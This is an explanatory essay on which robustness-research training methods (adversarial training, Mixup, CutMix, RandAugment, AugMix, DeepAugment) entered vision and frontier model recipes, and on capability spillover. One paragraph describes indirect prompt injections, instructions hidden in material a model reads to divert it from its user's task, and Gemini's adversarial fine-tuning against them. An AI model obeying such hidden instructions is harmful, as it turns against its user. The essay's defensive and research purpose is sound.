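# Which robustness methods entered the training of frontier AI models

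## What counts as a robustness-derived technique, and what counts as adopting it?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs are hostile, damaged or unlike its training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of four open problems in making machine learning safe. Robustness researchers have developed many training methods, such as distorting training images, attacking a model while training it, and averaging several trained models into one. Some of these methods later entered the training recipes of leading models, while others have stayed in academic papers. A recipe is the full list of data, losses, optimiser settings and regularisers (methods that limit overfitting) used to train a model.

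It matters which robustness methods entered frontier training, because funding a method that also makes models better at everything else speeds up AI progress as well as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such side effects "capabilities externalities". General capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They do not treat gains in these as bad in themselves, since a more capable model can avoid more accidents and can also do more harm. They object that a researcher who raises a safety score by making the whole model smarter has not clearly made anything safer.

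Capability spillover is the gain in general capability from work aimed at robustness. Its size is disputed. Estimating it requires a rule for deciding which techniques to credit to robustness research and another for deciding when a leading developer has adopted one, and neither rule is obvious.

### Three aims under one name

Part of the trouble is that "robustness" covers at least three different aims.

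One goal of robustness methods is to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. For example, a malware author might rewrite a malicious file until an antivirus classifier lets it through. In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 78.4% to 27.2% by shifting each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. ImageNet is a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers conventionally keep alterations small, but real attackers need not. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a malware file does not have to resemble any harmless file, so long as the detector misses it.

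Corrupted inputs involve no opponent at all. Snow falls in front of a camera, fog hides half the street, or the photographer's hand shakes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C by applying 15 such corruptions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet photographs. They also wrote down how this aim differs from the adversarial one. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its true label $y$, corruption robustness is

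$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

and adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The corruption formula averages over the corruptions $c$ that weather and cameras produce. The adversarial formula takes the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker can tailor to the classifier within a small budget $b$.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that image classifiers became more accurate without becoming noticeably more robust. Between AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, and the later ResNet-50, error on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Error on corrupted photographs fell too, but the extra error that corruption added hardly changed from the AlexNet classifiers to the ResNets. A rising robustness score can therefore be a by-product of general progress, so it isn't enough to show spillover from robustness research.

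The remaining aim concerns distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may be used at a new one, where the slides look different even though nobody has tampered with them and nothing has damaged them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets with such shifts. Some involve places or sources absent from training, such as a new hospital or wildlife camera. Others involve groups that were present in training but in different proportions. In one example, a model that labels land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa.

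Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can perform well on corrupted images and still fail on a new dataset, and that a method that improved performance on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on real satellite imagery. The claim "robustness research improved this model" is therefore too vague to test unless we specify what the model should be robust to.

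### Training against the worst case

The method most closely tied to the field is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on adversarial examples generated against it or a similar model. From early on it had two purposes. Kurakin and colleagues define it as training on such examples either to make a model more robust to attack or to reduce its error on clean (unaltered) inputs. Accuracy on clean test inputs, called clean accuracy, is the usual measure of what a model loses or gains in ordinary performance when it is made more robust.

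The standard mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In ordinary training, engineers adjust a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower its average loss $L$, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

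For each input $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, the attacker searches a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some limit. If the trainer gets the worst-case loss close to zero, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds, but the objective gives no protection against attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$.

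In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, whose sign at each pixel indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. The attacker then moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result is outside the allowed region, the projection $\Pi$ maps it to the nearest permitted image. After several rounds, the trainer updates the model on the final image and its true label, as with an ordinary training example.

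The repetition matters. Kurakin and colleagues trained their ImageNet network against single-step attacks, and its accuracy under such attacks rose from 27.2% to 74.5% at the 8-level limit. Against a multi-step attack of the same size, its accuracy was only 3.0%. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD itself and got better results, though on much easier data. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that other attacks that rely on gradients will not do much better. This is decent evidence but not proof, and they concede that isolated, stronger attacks may exist.

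In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, the single-step adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. Earlier researchers had seen clean accuracy rise on smaller datasets. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset but hurts when it underfits a large one. If they are right, the technique's spillover can be positive or negative depending on the setting.

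The stage of training also matters. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from broad data; a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Each PGD step requires an extra gradient computation, so a developer may reject PGD in pretraining, which has traditionally used most of the computing, but accept a similar method in a short run at the end.

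A technique's aim also affects how much spillover to expect from it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared robustness scores with ordinary ImageNet accuracy across 63 adversarially trained image models. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, had a rank correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Scores under PGD attack had a correlation of −41.8%, meaning that more accurate models tended to withstand the attack less well. These figures suggest that "robustness" on hard natural photographs is nearly the same as accuracy, while robustness to PGD is a different property. They do not measure spillover, since a correlation across finished models cannot show what any one training method contributed.

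### Where a technique comes from

A robustness-derived technique is a training method whose founding work, or whose direct ancestor, aimed at robustness. This definition is hard to apply because the people who invent training methods often have several aims, and because similar mathematics appears in work with quite different motives. It helps to separate three kinds of origin.

A technique has a direct origin if robustness was the main aim of the paper that introduced it. PGD training is a clear example. Another is the image method that *AugMix* (2019) introduced to improve robustness and uncertainty estimates. The method blends several randomly distorted versions of a picture and penalises the classifier if its answers vary between blends.

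A technique has a shared origin if robustness was one of several aims behind it. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced *mixup*, which trains networks on blends of two examples and of their labels. They wanted to reduce both memorisation and sensitivity to adversarial examples, and they also reported better accuracy on ordinary inputs.

An origin is merely formal if the technique uses the same mathematics as a robustness method but for a different purpose. For example, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) solve a min-max problem of the same form as the one in adversarial training, but they apply the worst-case change to the model's parameters instead of its input. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

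A technique's mathematical form is weak grounds for crediting robustness research with it. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work long predates research on adversarial images. Two groups can draw on the same old idea independently, so we would want some evidence that a technique's inventors got the idea from robustness research before crediting the field.

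A single recipe shows how much the choice of rule matters. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, an image classifier from researchers at Facebook, along with a full list of training settings. Four of these settings alter training images in ways that go beyond the usual flips and crops. According to *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), RandAugment picks transformations at random from a fixed set, Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes a piece of one image onto another, and Random Erasing blanks out a patch or fills it with noise.

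None of the four has a clearly direct origin in robustness research. RandAugment's selling point was that it spared engineers a compute-intensive search for good augmentations. Random Erasing is harder to place, because *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) mentions both less overfitting and robustness to occlusion in the same sentence of its abstract. Occlusion occurs when, for example, a parked car hides half a pedestrian. CutMix is a borderline case. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) aimed to make classifiers better at recognising and locating objects, and they mention robustness to corrupted inputs near the end of their abstract, as something they "also show".

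| Rule for counting a technique | Techniques in the DeiT recipe that qualify | Count out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness was the main aim | None | 0 |
| Robustness was a stated aim, alone or among others | Mixup, Random Erasing | 2 |
| As above, plus CutMix for its reported robustness gain | Mixup, Random Erasing, CutMix | 3 |

Robustness research therefore contributed none, half or most of this recipe's image augmentation, depending on the rule. The rule that accepts a stated robustness aim seems the most sensible. The strictest rule drops Mixup, although the first sentence of the Mixup paper's abstract mentions adversarial examples. The loosest would credit the field with a method because someone ran an additional test on it. Even the sensible rule determines only whether a technique belongs on the list. When a technique came from both robustness and accuracy research, part of any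 capability gain is owed to people who were pursuing accuracy anyway and might well have found the same technique, and there is no clean way to divide the credit.

### How far a technique has got

Adoption comes in degrees as well, and a claim that the industry "uses" some method can mean any of these:

1. Research papers only. Academics have tested the method, but nobody has released a large model that they trained with it.
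2. A released large checkpoint. Someone has trained a large model with the method and published its parameters. This shows that the method works at scale. It does not show that anybody depends on it.
3. A standard public recipe. The method is among the default settings that other teams copy when they train their own models.
4. A documented flagship model. A developer states, in its own publication, that it used the method on one of its main models.

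The augmentations in DeiT became part of a standard public training recipe. DeiT built on timm, a shared code library for image models that already included a training procedure for this type of network, and used its versions of RandAugment and Random Erasing. Once a method is in such a library, other teams can adopt it by changing a setting, perhaps without considering its original purpose. But DeiT, with 86 million parameters in its main version, was not a frontier model. That term is best kept for the most capable general models of their time and their image encoders, the components that convert pictures into a form the rest of the model can process. A method's place in a popular recipe makes its use in training frontier models more likely, but each case still needs checking.

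At the flagship level, for example, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini, its main family of models, against prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads in order to divert it from its user's task. Evidence at this level depends on what companies choose to disclose. If a published recipe omits a method, that is some evidence that the developer didn't use it, but a partial or secret recipe is very little evidence either way.

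Adoption, even in a flagship model, also doesn't prove spillover into general capability. A developer may adopt adversarial training purely because it improves security, even though it slightly reduces general capability. Testing for spillover requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of the training recipe and measures the difference. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly ask safety researchers to report the change in the safety score alongside the change in a measure that tracks general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy.

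## Which robustness methods entered the recipes of vision models?

The best evidence comes from image augmentation, in which engineers randomly alter training images so that a network rarely trains on the same image twice. Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing became default settings for ImageNet classifiers in 2021 and 2022. AugMix and DeepAugment, which researchers designed specifically for robustness, did not become defaults, even though neither made classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs. By 2025, well-known published image encoders had dropped most of the first four methods.

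### How each method alters a picture

Mixup makes one training example out of two. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two random training images and $y_i$ and $y_j$ their labels, Zhang and colleagues train the network on

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the correct category. The program draws a new share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time from a Beta distribution, and the setting $\alpha$ controls how even the blends are. At $\alpha=0.2$, the value for ResNet-50, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so a typical blend is one picture with a faint trace of another.

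Suppose $x_i$ shows a dog, $x_j$ shows a cat, and $\lambda$ comes out at 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture becomes $0.7\times200+0.3\times100=170$. The label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, and the usual loss is

$$-0.7\ln p_{\text{dog}}-0.3\ln p_{\text{cat}},$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{cat}}$ are the probabilities the network gives. If it answers 90% dog and 10% cat, its loss is 0.76. If it answers 70% and 30%, its loss is 0.61, the lowest available. Training therefore pushes the network to change its answer gradually as one picture fades into another.

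Mixup was designed partly to resist adversarial examples, but it did much less for that aim than its later popularity might suggest. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 4 levels, using the classifier's own gradients. Mixup cut the error rate under a single-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but it was no defence against a ten-step attack, where the error rate was 99.9% without it and 99.6% with it. It did better when the attacker had to prepare the images on a different network, cutting the error rate under the ten-step attack from 57.3% to 40.9%.

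Mixup's effect on clean accuracy was more dependable, given enough training. Over 200 epochs (passes through the training data), it lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.6% to 22.1%, but over 90 epochs the improvement was only 0.2 points.

CutMix also combines two images, but it cuts a rectangle out of one and fills the hole with the same region of the other. It weights the two labels by the area each image occupies. At $\lambda=0.75$ the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, which is 112 by 112 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and the label becomes 0.75 for the first image's category and 0.25 for the second's. Yun and colleagues thought that Mixup's blends looked unnatural and that methods that blank out a region waste pixels. They wanted a classifier that uses the whole object, not only its most distinctive part.

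*CutMix* bases its claim of improved robustness on tests with adversarial attacks, images with a blanked-out centre or border, and blends of two images, none of which involve fog, noise or blur. When *AugMix* compared methods on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, networks trained with CutMix averaged 30.3% error, compared with 29.0% for ordinary training and 23.5% for Mixup. These results are a poor reason to credit CutMix to robustness research. CutMix has a better claim through Mixup, from which it takes its proportional labels and its random draw of $\lambda$, but that claim is still weak because CutMix owes just as much to earlier methods for erasing parts of images.

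*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) alters training images without changing their labels. It picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14, such as rotating, shearing, sharpening or changing the contrast, and applies them one after another at a common strength $M$. The earlier AutoAugment method had used about 15,000 hours of GPU time to find good operations for an object-detection task, whereas RandAugment was tuned for the same task by trying six settings. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, equal to AutoAugment. The paper leaves the method's effect on robustness as an open question, so RandAugment does not count as robustness-derived.

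AugMix uses similar operations, borrowed from AutoAugment, for a different purpose. The program runs the original picture through three separate chains of one to three random operations, then averages the three results with random weights. It blends that average back into the original, which keeps the picture from drifting too far from anything recognisable. It does all this twice, and the network classifies the original and both altered versions. The loss is

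$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\beta\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2),$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's three answers and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the three answers agree and grows as they diverge.

AugMix was developed as a robustness method. To keep the test fair, its training augmentations excluded operations such as brightness and contrast that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so those corruptions appeared only at test time. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where the older AlexNet network scores 100.

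*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment. The method passes each training picture through a network built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly zeroing, negating or shuffling some of that network's weights and internal signals. The output has odd textures and colours, but still shows the same object and keeps its label. The classifier then trains on the clean and distorted pictures together.

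"The Many Faces of Robustness" tested DeepAugment on ImageNet-R, a new set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 57.8%, and adding AugMix reduced it to 53.2%. But on photographs of shopfronts, error roughly doubled when the test moved from North America to France, and none of the augmentations tested helped much.

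### What the standard recipes kept

DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Vision transformers usually need more data than older convolutional networks. The first vision transformer's ImageNet recipe included none of the four popular augmentations, and its main version reached 77.9% accuracy. DeiT used all four and reached 81.8%, or 83.1% at the image size used by the earlier model. Other settings also changed, so the gain can't all be attributed to augmentation.

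*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* includes the most informative ablation of the four. Removing RandAugment lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.6%, and replacing it with AutoAugment recovered most of the loss. Removing either Mixup or CutMix alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.1 points, depending on which was removed. Removing both lowered it by 6.0 points, more than the two separate losses combined. Each method evidently compensates partly for the absence of the other, so we can't assign either a single value in an account of spillover.

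The researchers kept all other settings fixed when they removed a method, and those settings might not have suited the reduced recipe. The run without Random Erasing reached only 4.3% accuracy. The network had failed to train, possibly because the settings were not retuned, so this result is not useful evidence of what Random Erasing adds when training succeeds.

*Swin Transformer* (2021) kept RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing from DeiT's recipe. It dropped repeated augmentation and a running average of the weights because they did not improve results. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) used the same four augmentations in its ablation runs. Neither paper reports how much each augmentation helped. By then the augmentations were standard, and the researchers were studying architecture.

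In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the transformers' lead came from their training. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional design from 2015, with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, including all four augmentations. This raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the architecture. They then changed the design, which led to the ConvNeXt family and raised accuracy to 82.0%, against 81.3% for the comparable Swin model.

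The 2.7 points from training come from several changes made together, as Liu and colleagues also switched optimiser, added other regularisers and trained for 300 epochs instead of 90. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that it makes little sense to split the gain between longer training and augmentation, because longer training helped only when augmentation gave the network something new to learn. Their ResNet-50 gained nothing from going from 90 to 200 epochs without Mixup, but improved by 1.2 points with it.

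In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the same network's accuracy further, to 80.4% after 600 epochs. Their three main procedures use RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, without Random Erasing. They also changed the labels that Mixup and CutMix produce, so that dog and cat in the earlier example would both be set to 1, reasoning that a person could recognise both animals. Going back to shares that add up to 1 lowered accuracy from 79.85% to 79.57% in their 300-epoch procedure.

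That difference is small but probably real, since accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across 100 runs that differed only in random seed. The other augmentation tests slightly changed the strength of Mixup or RandAugment and also moved the result by less than 0.3 points. None of them removed either method, so they show that the settings were well tuned but not how much either method contributed.

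| Method | Origin | Use in the DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 recipes | Gain in clean ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Shared | All four | 0.2 points over 90 epochs, 1.5 over 200 |
| Random Erasing | Shared | DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt; some alternative ResNet-50 procedures | No usable figure from these recipes |
| CutMix | Accuracy, with labels borrowed from Mixup | All four | 2.3 points over 300 epochs |
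| RandAugment | Accuracy | All four | 1.3 points |
| AugMix | Direct | None | 1.5 points over 180 epochs |
| DeepAugment | Direct | None | 0.4 points, on 200 of the 1,000 categories |

The gains come from separate experiments with different training lengths, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. When Yun and colleagues compared methods on the same 300-epoch schedule, CutMix gained 2.3 points and Mixup gained 1.1. They reported each network's best score during training, which slightly inflates every result.

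### Why AugMix and DeepAugment stayed out

Robustness methods often reduce accuracy, but that is at most part of the explanation, because some improve it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison on 200 ImageNet categories, adversarial training raised error on clean images from the baseline of 7.9% to 25.1%, while AugMix lowered it to 7.1% and DeepAugment to 7.5%. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment raised it slightly, to 8.0%.

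On the full ImageNet test, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The resulting accuracy of 77.6% matches what Cubuk and colleagues reported for RandAugment on the same architecture. Two of them, Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, also worked on AugMix, and the two papers appeared about three months apart. A developer choosing between the methods for this network in 2020 would have had a strong reason to prefer AugMix for its robustness, since RandAugment was no more accurate.

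AugMix was also available to people training vision models. Wightman and colleagues list it among the augmentations in timm, the library behind DeiT's recipe, but they don't use it in any of the seven ResNet-50 training procedures they published (three main ones and four alternatives).

None of the recipes explains why it leaves out AugMix and DeepAugment. I think the most likely reason is the extra computation they require, though this is partly a guess. AugMix runs the network on three versions of every picture, which roughly triples the computation per training example. DeepAugment requires running the whole dataset through two other networks first, then training on the distorted copies as well as the originals. RandAugment needs only one version of each picture and reaches the same accuracy.

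AugMix also combines poorly with Mixup. In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using both gave an error of 13.3%, compared with 11.2% for AugMix alone. A team already using Mixup might have had to drop it to get the full benefit of AugMix.

Wightman and colleagues set out to maximise ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not to gain that benefit. With that goal, a method that needs more computation than its rival for the same accuracy will be rejected, even if it does far better on a measure nobody is optimising. Mixup stayed in the recipe because it raised accuracy on ordinary photographs with almost no extra computation, and its failure against ten-step attacks didn't count against it.

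Developers who used the popular recipes with RandAugment probably gained some robustness as a by-product of the search for accuracy, though less than AugMix would have given them. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared several augmentations on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. Every method that produced at least some pictures close to the originals beat ordinary training in overall robustness. AugMix, which produces many such pictures, was among the best. A method that repaints every image in another style produced none and did not improve robustness.

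### Image encoders trained on billions of pictures

ImageNet recipes matter less to frontier models than they once did. The image encoders in current multimodal systems learn from far larger datasets, often of captioned images. There are two reasons to expect the old augmentations to become less common at that scale.

Augmentation partly substitutes for more training data. DeiT's developers relied on it because they wanted to train a transformer on ImageNet alone. Cubuk and colleagues trained one network on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that augmentation could add 3.0 points of accuracy with a small training set but 1.5 with a larger one. The best distortion strength increased with the amount of data, but a network that sees billions of different photographs still needs less artificial variety.

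The other reason is that captions are harder to average than class labels. Mixup can label a blended image 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat" because both are entries in a fixed list, but there is no equally natural way to average "my sister's terrier on Brighton beach" with "tabby asleep on a keyboard".

Recipes had begun to get simpler even on ImageNet. *DeiT III* (2022) replaced RandAugment with 3-Augment, a hand-made scheme modelled on the augmentations in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels. 3-Augment was simpler than the alternatives and worked best for vision transformers. On a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, RandAugment did about as well as 3-Augment, and AutoAugment did better. So RandAugment was in the recipe partly because its inventors had tuned it for convolutional networks.

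Tschannen and colleagues at Google trained SigLIP 2, a prominent encoder from 2025, on about 10 billion images. The network learns to match each image with its caption, and the researchers left the images unaugmented for this task because they did not want augmentation to damage the match. They used augmented views only late in training, for an additional objective in which the network's description of a small crop must agree with its description of the whole image.

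Siméoni and colleagues at Meta built DINOv3 around that sort of agreement. They trained it on about 1.7 billion images without captions, and it learns by comparing large and small crops of the same picture. Augmentation creates the views being compared, so the method could not work without it, whereas a model that uses augmentation only as a regulariser could drop it and lose a few points.

This is much like AugMix's requirement that a network give the same answer to several versions of an image. The similarity is only in form, though, because *AugMix* itself cites consistency training from as early as 2014, and the DINO line of work grew out of self-supervised learning.

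Meta's Perception Encoder, by Bolya and colleagues, learns from pictures and captions, and its training does augment the pictures, using old, generic operations: heavy random cropping, changes of brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. None of the three teams describes using Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment, AugMix or DeepAugment. Robustness research therefore seems to contribute almost nothing directly to image augmentation for encoders of this kind, although it did contribute to augmentation for the ImageNet classifiers of 2021 and 2022.

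### Robustness test sets as a guide to the recipe

Robustness researchers also built test sets, which have lasted better than the augmentations they designed. At first developers used these sets mainly as a check. Wightman and colleagues, for example, tuned their training procedures on the standard ImageNet test photographs and worried that they might have overfitted to them. So they also measured accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had gathered by imitating ImageNet's original collection process.

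Over 100 runs with different random seeds, accuracy averaged 79.7% on the standard set and 68.0% on ImageNet-V2. The run that scored best on one was not the best on the other, which suggests that part of any record score is luck. The robustness test set was used here to improve the measurement, not to choose the training methods. Liu and colleagues likewise used ordinary ImageNet accuracy to guide their redesign, and reported that the finished ConvNeXts also performed well on robustness tests.

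Bolya and colleagues developed the Perception Encoder by starting from a standard recipe for learning from captions and changing it step by step. At each step, they tracked ordinary ImageNet accuracy and an average over several test sets that included ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings). Hendrycks and colleagues had introduced ImageNet-R together with the training method DeepAugment, but only the test set helped to shape this leading encoder's recipe.

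The value of this influence is hard to judge. Ren and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-A track ordinary accuracy almost exactly, so a developer who selects for a robustness average may be selecting mostly for general capability. But Bolya and colleagues found that several changes to the recipe improved the robustness average noticeably more than ImageNet accuracy. A developer who watched only ImageNet accuracy would have undervalued those changes and might have left some of them out.

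## Why did adversarial training on images stay out of large-scale vision pretraining?

Training a vision model only on adversarial images makes it more resistant to attack but much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training it on both clean and adversarial images can improve its accuracy on ordinary photographs if engineers keep a few of its parameters separate for the two kinds of image. However, the published ImageNet gains are roughly one point at best, and the original method needs seven times the computation. Neither approach appealed much to teams that wanted the most accuracy from a fixed compute budget.

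### The cost in clean accuracy

In an early ImageNet experiment, Kurakin and colleagues lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy through adversarial training, or 0.6 with a slightly deeper network, but the resulting models resisted only single-step attacks. When they trained on multi-step attacks instead, they gained no robustness and could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, obtained robustness to attacks with many steps, but with much greater drawbacks. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, against a 30-step PGD attack, which repeatedly follows the model's gradients to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong category. The attack could shift each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. With ordinary training, the network classified 78.9% of clean images correctly. They then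 kept the adversarial images fixed and varied how many clean images they mixed in.

| Clean images per 100 adversarial images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a 10-step attack | Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 40 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Removing the clean images from training lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points and nearly doubled accuracy under the long attack. In a test with only ten attack steps, the evenly mixed network would have looked better on both clean and adversarial accuracy, even though it was less robust to the long attack.

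Larger networks helped, but not enough. With a slightly improved procedure, increasing the depth from 152 to 638 layers raised accuracy under the long attack from 42.2% to 46.7%, but clean accuracy stayed below 70%.

Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering almost two-thirds of the loss, so the main filters had evidently learned features that worked on clean images too. When they instead kept filters trained on clean images and retrained the normalisation layers on adversarial ones, the network still scored 0% under the long attack.

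### Is the trade-off inherent?

If no method could deliver both accuracy and robustness, developers who wanted accuracy would have been right to ignore adversarial training altogether. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

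A classifier's error under attack is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error counts the images it gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error counts those it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The training method TRADES lets an engineer choose how much weight to put on boundary error. The equation does not settle whether both errors can be small at once.

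Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that sometimes a classifier cannot be both robust and highly accurate. Their proof uses an artificial task in which the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

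Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$. Each is nearly useless alone, but when $y=+1$ their average has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is clearly more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, the mean of the average becomes $-0.03$, and the accurate classifier is wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so the shift doesn't change its sign, and the classifier that relies on it is still right 95% of the time.

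Tsipras and colleagues generalised this to every possible classifier. If a classifier's ordinary error on this task is $\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the task itself.

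The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but whether classifying photographs of dogs and cats is one of them is an empirical question. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is not, based on the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differed by about 54 levels or more in at least one colour value, while attackers in standard experiments may change each value by at most 8. Classes in the other three datasets were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in two of them.

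Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class makes no mistakes, and no alteration smaller than $r$ can change its answer. They attribute the observed trade-off to current training methods, which produce networks that generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap between performance on training images and performance on new ones.

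Their ideal classifier, though, measures distance to every possible image of a class, and no real dataset contains them all. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that, for any dataset size, there are two-class tasks on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% accuracy under attack, where random guessing would get 50%. This happens even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for these tasks and one that is accurate without attacks is easy to learn.

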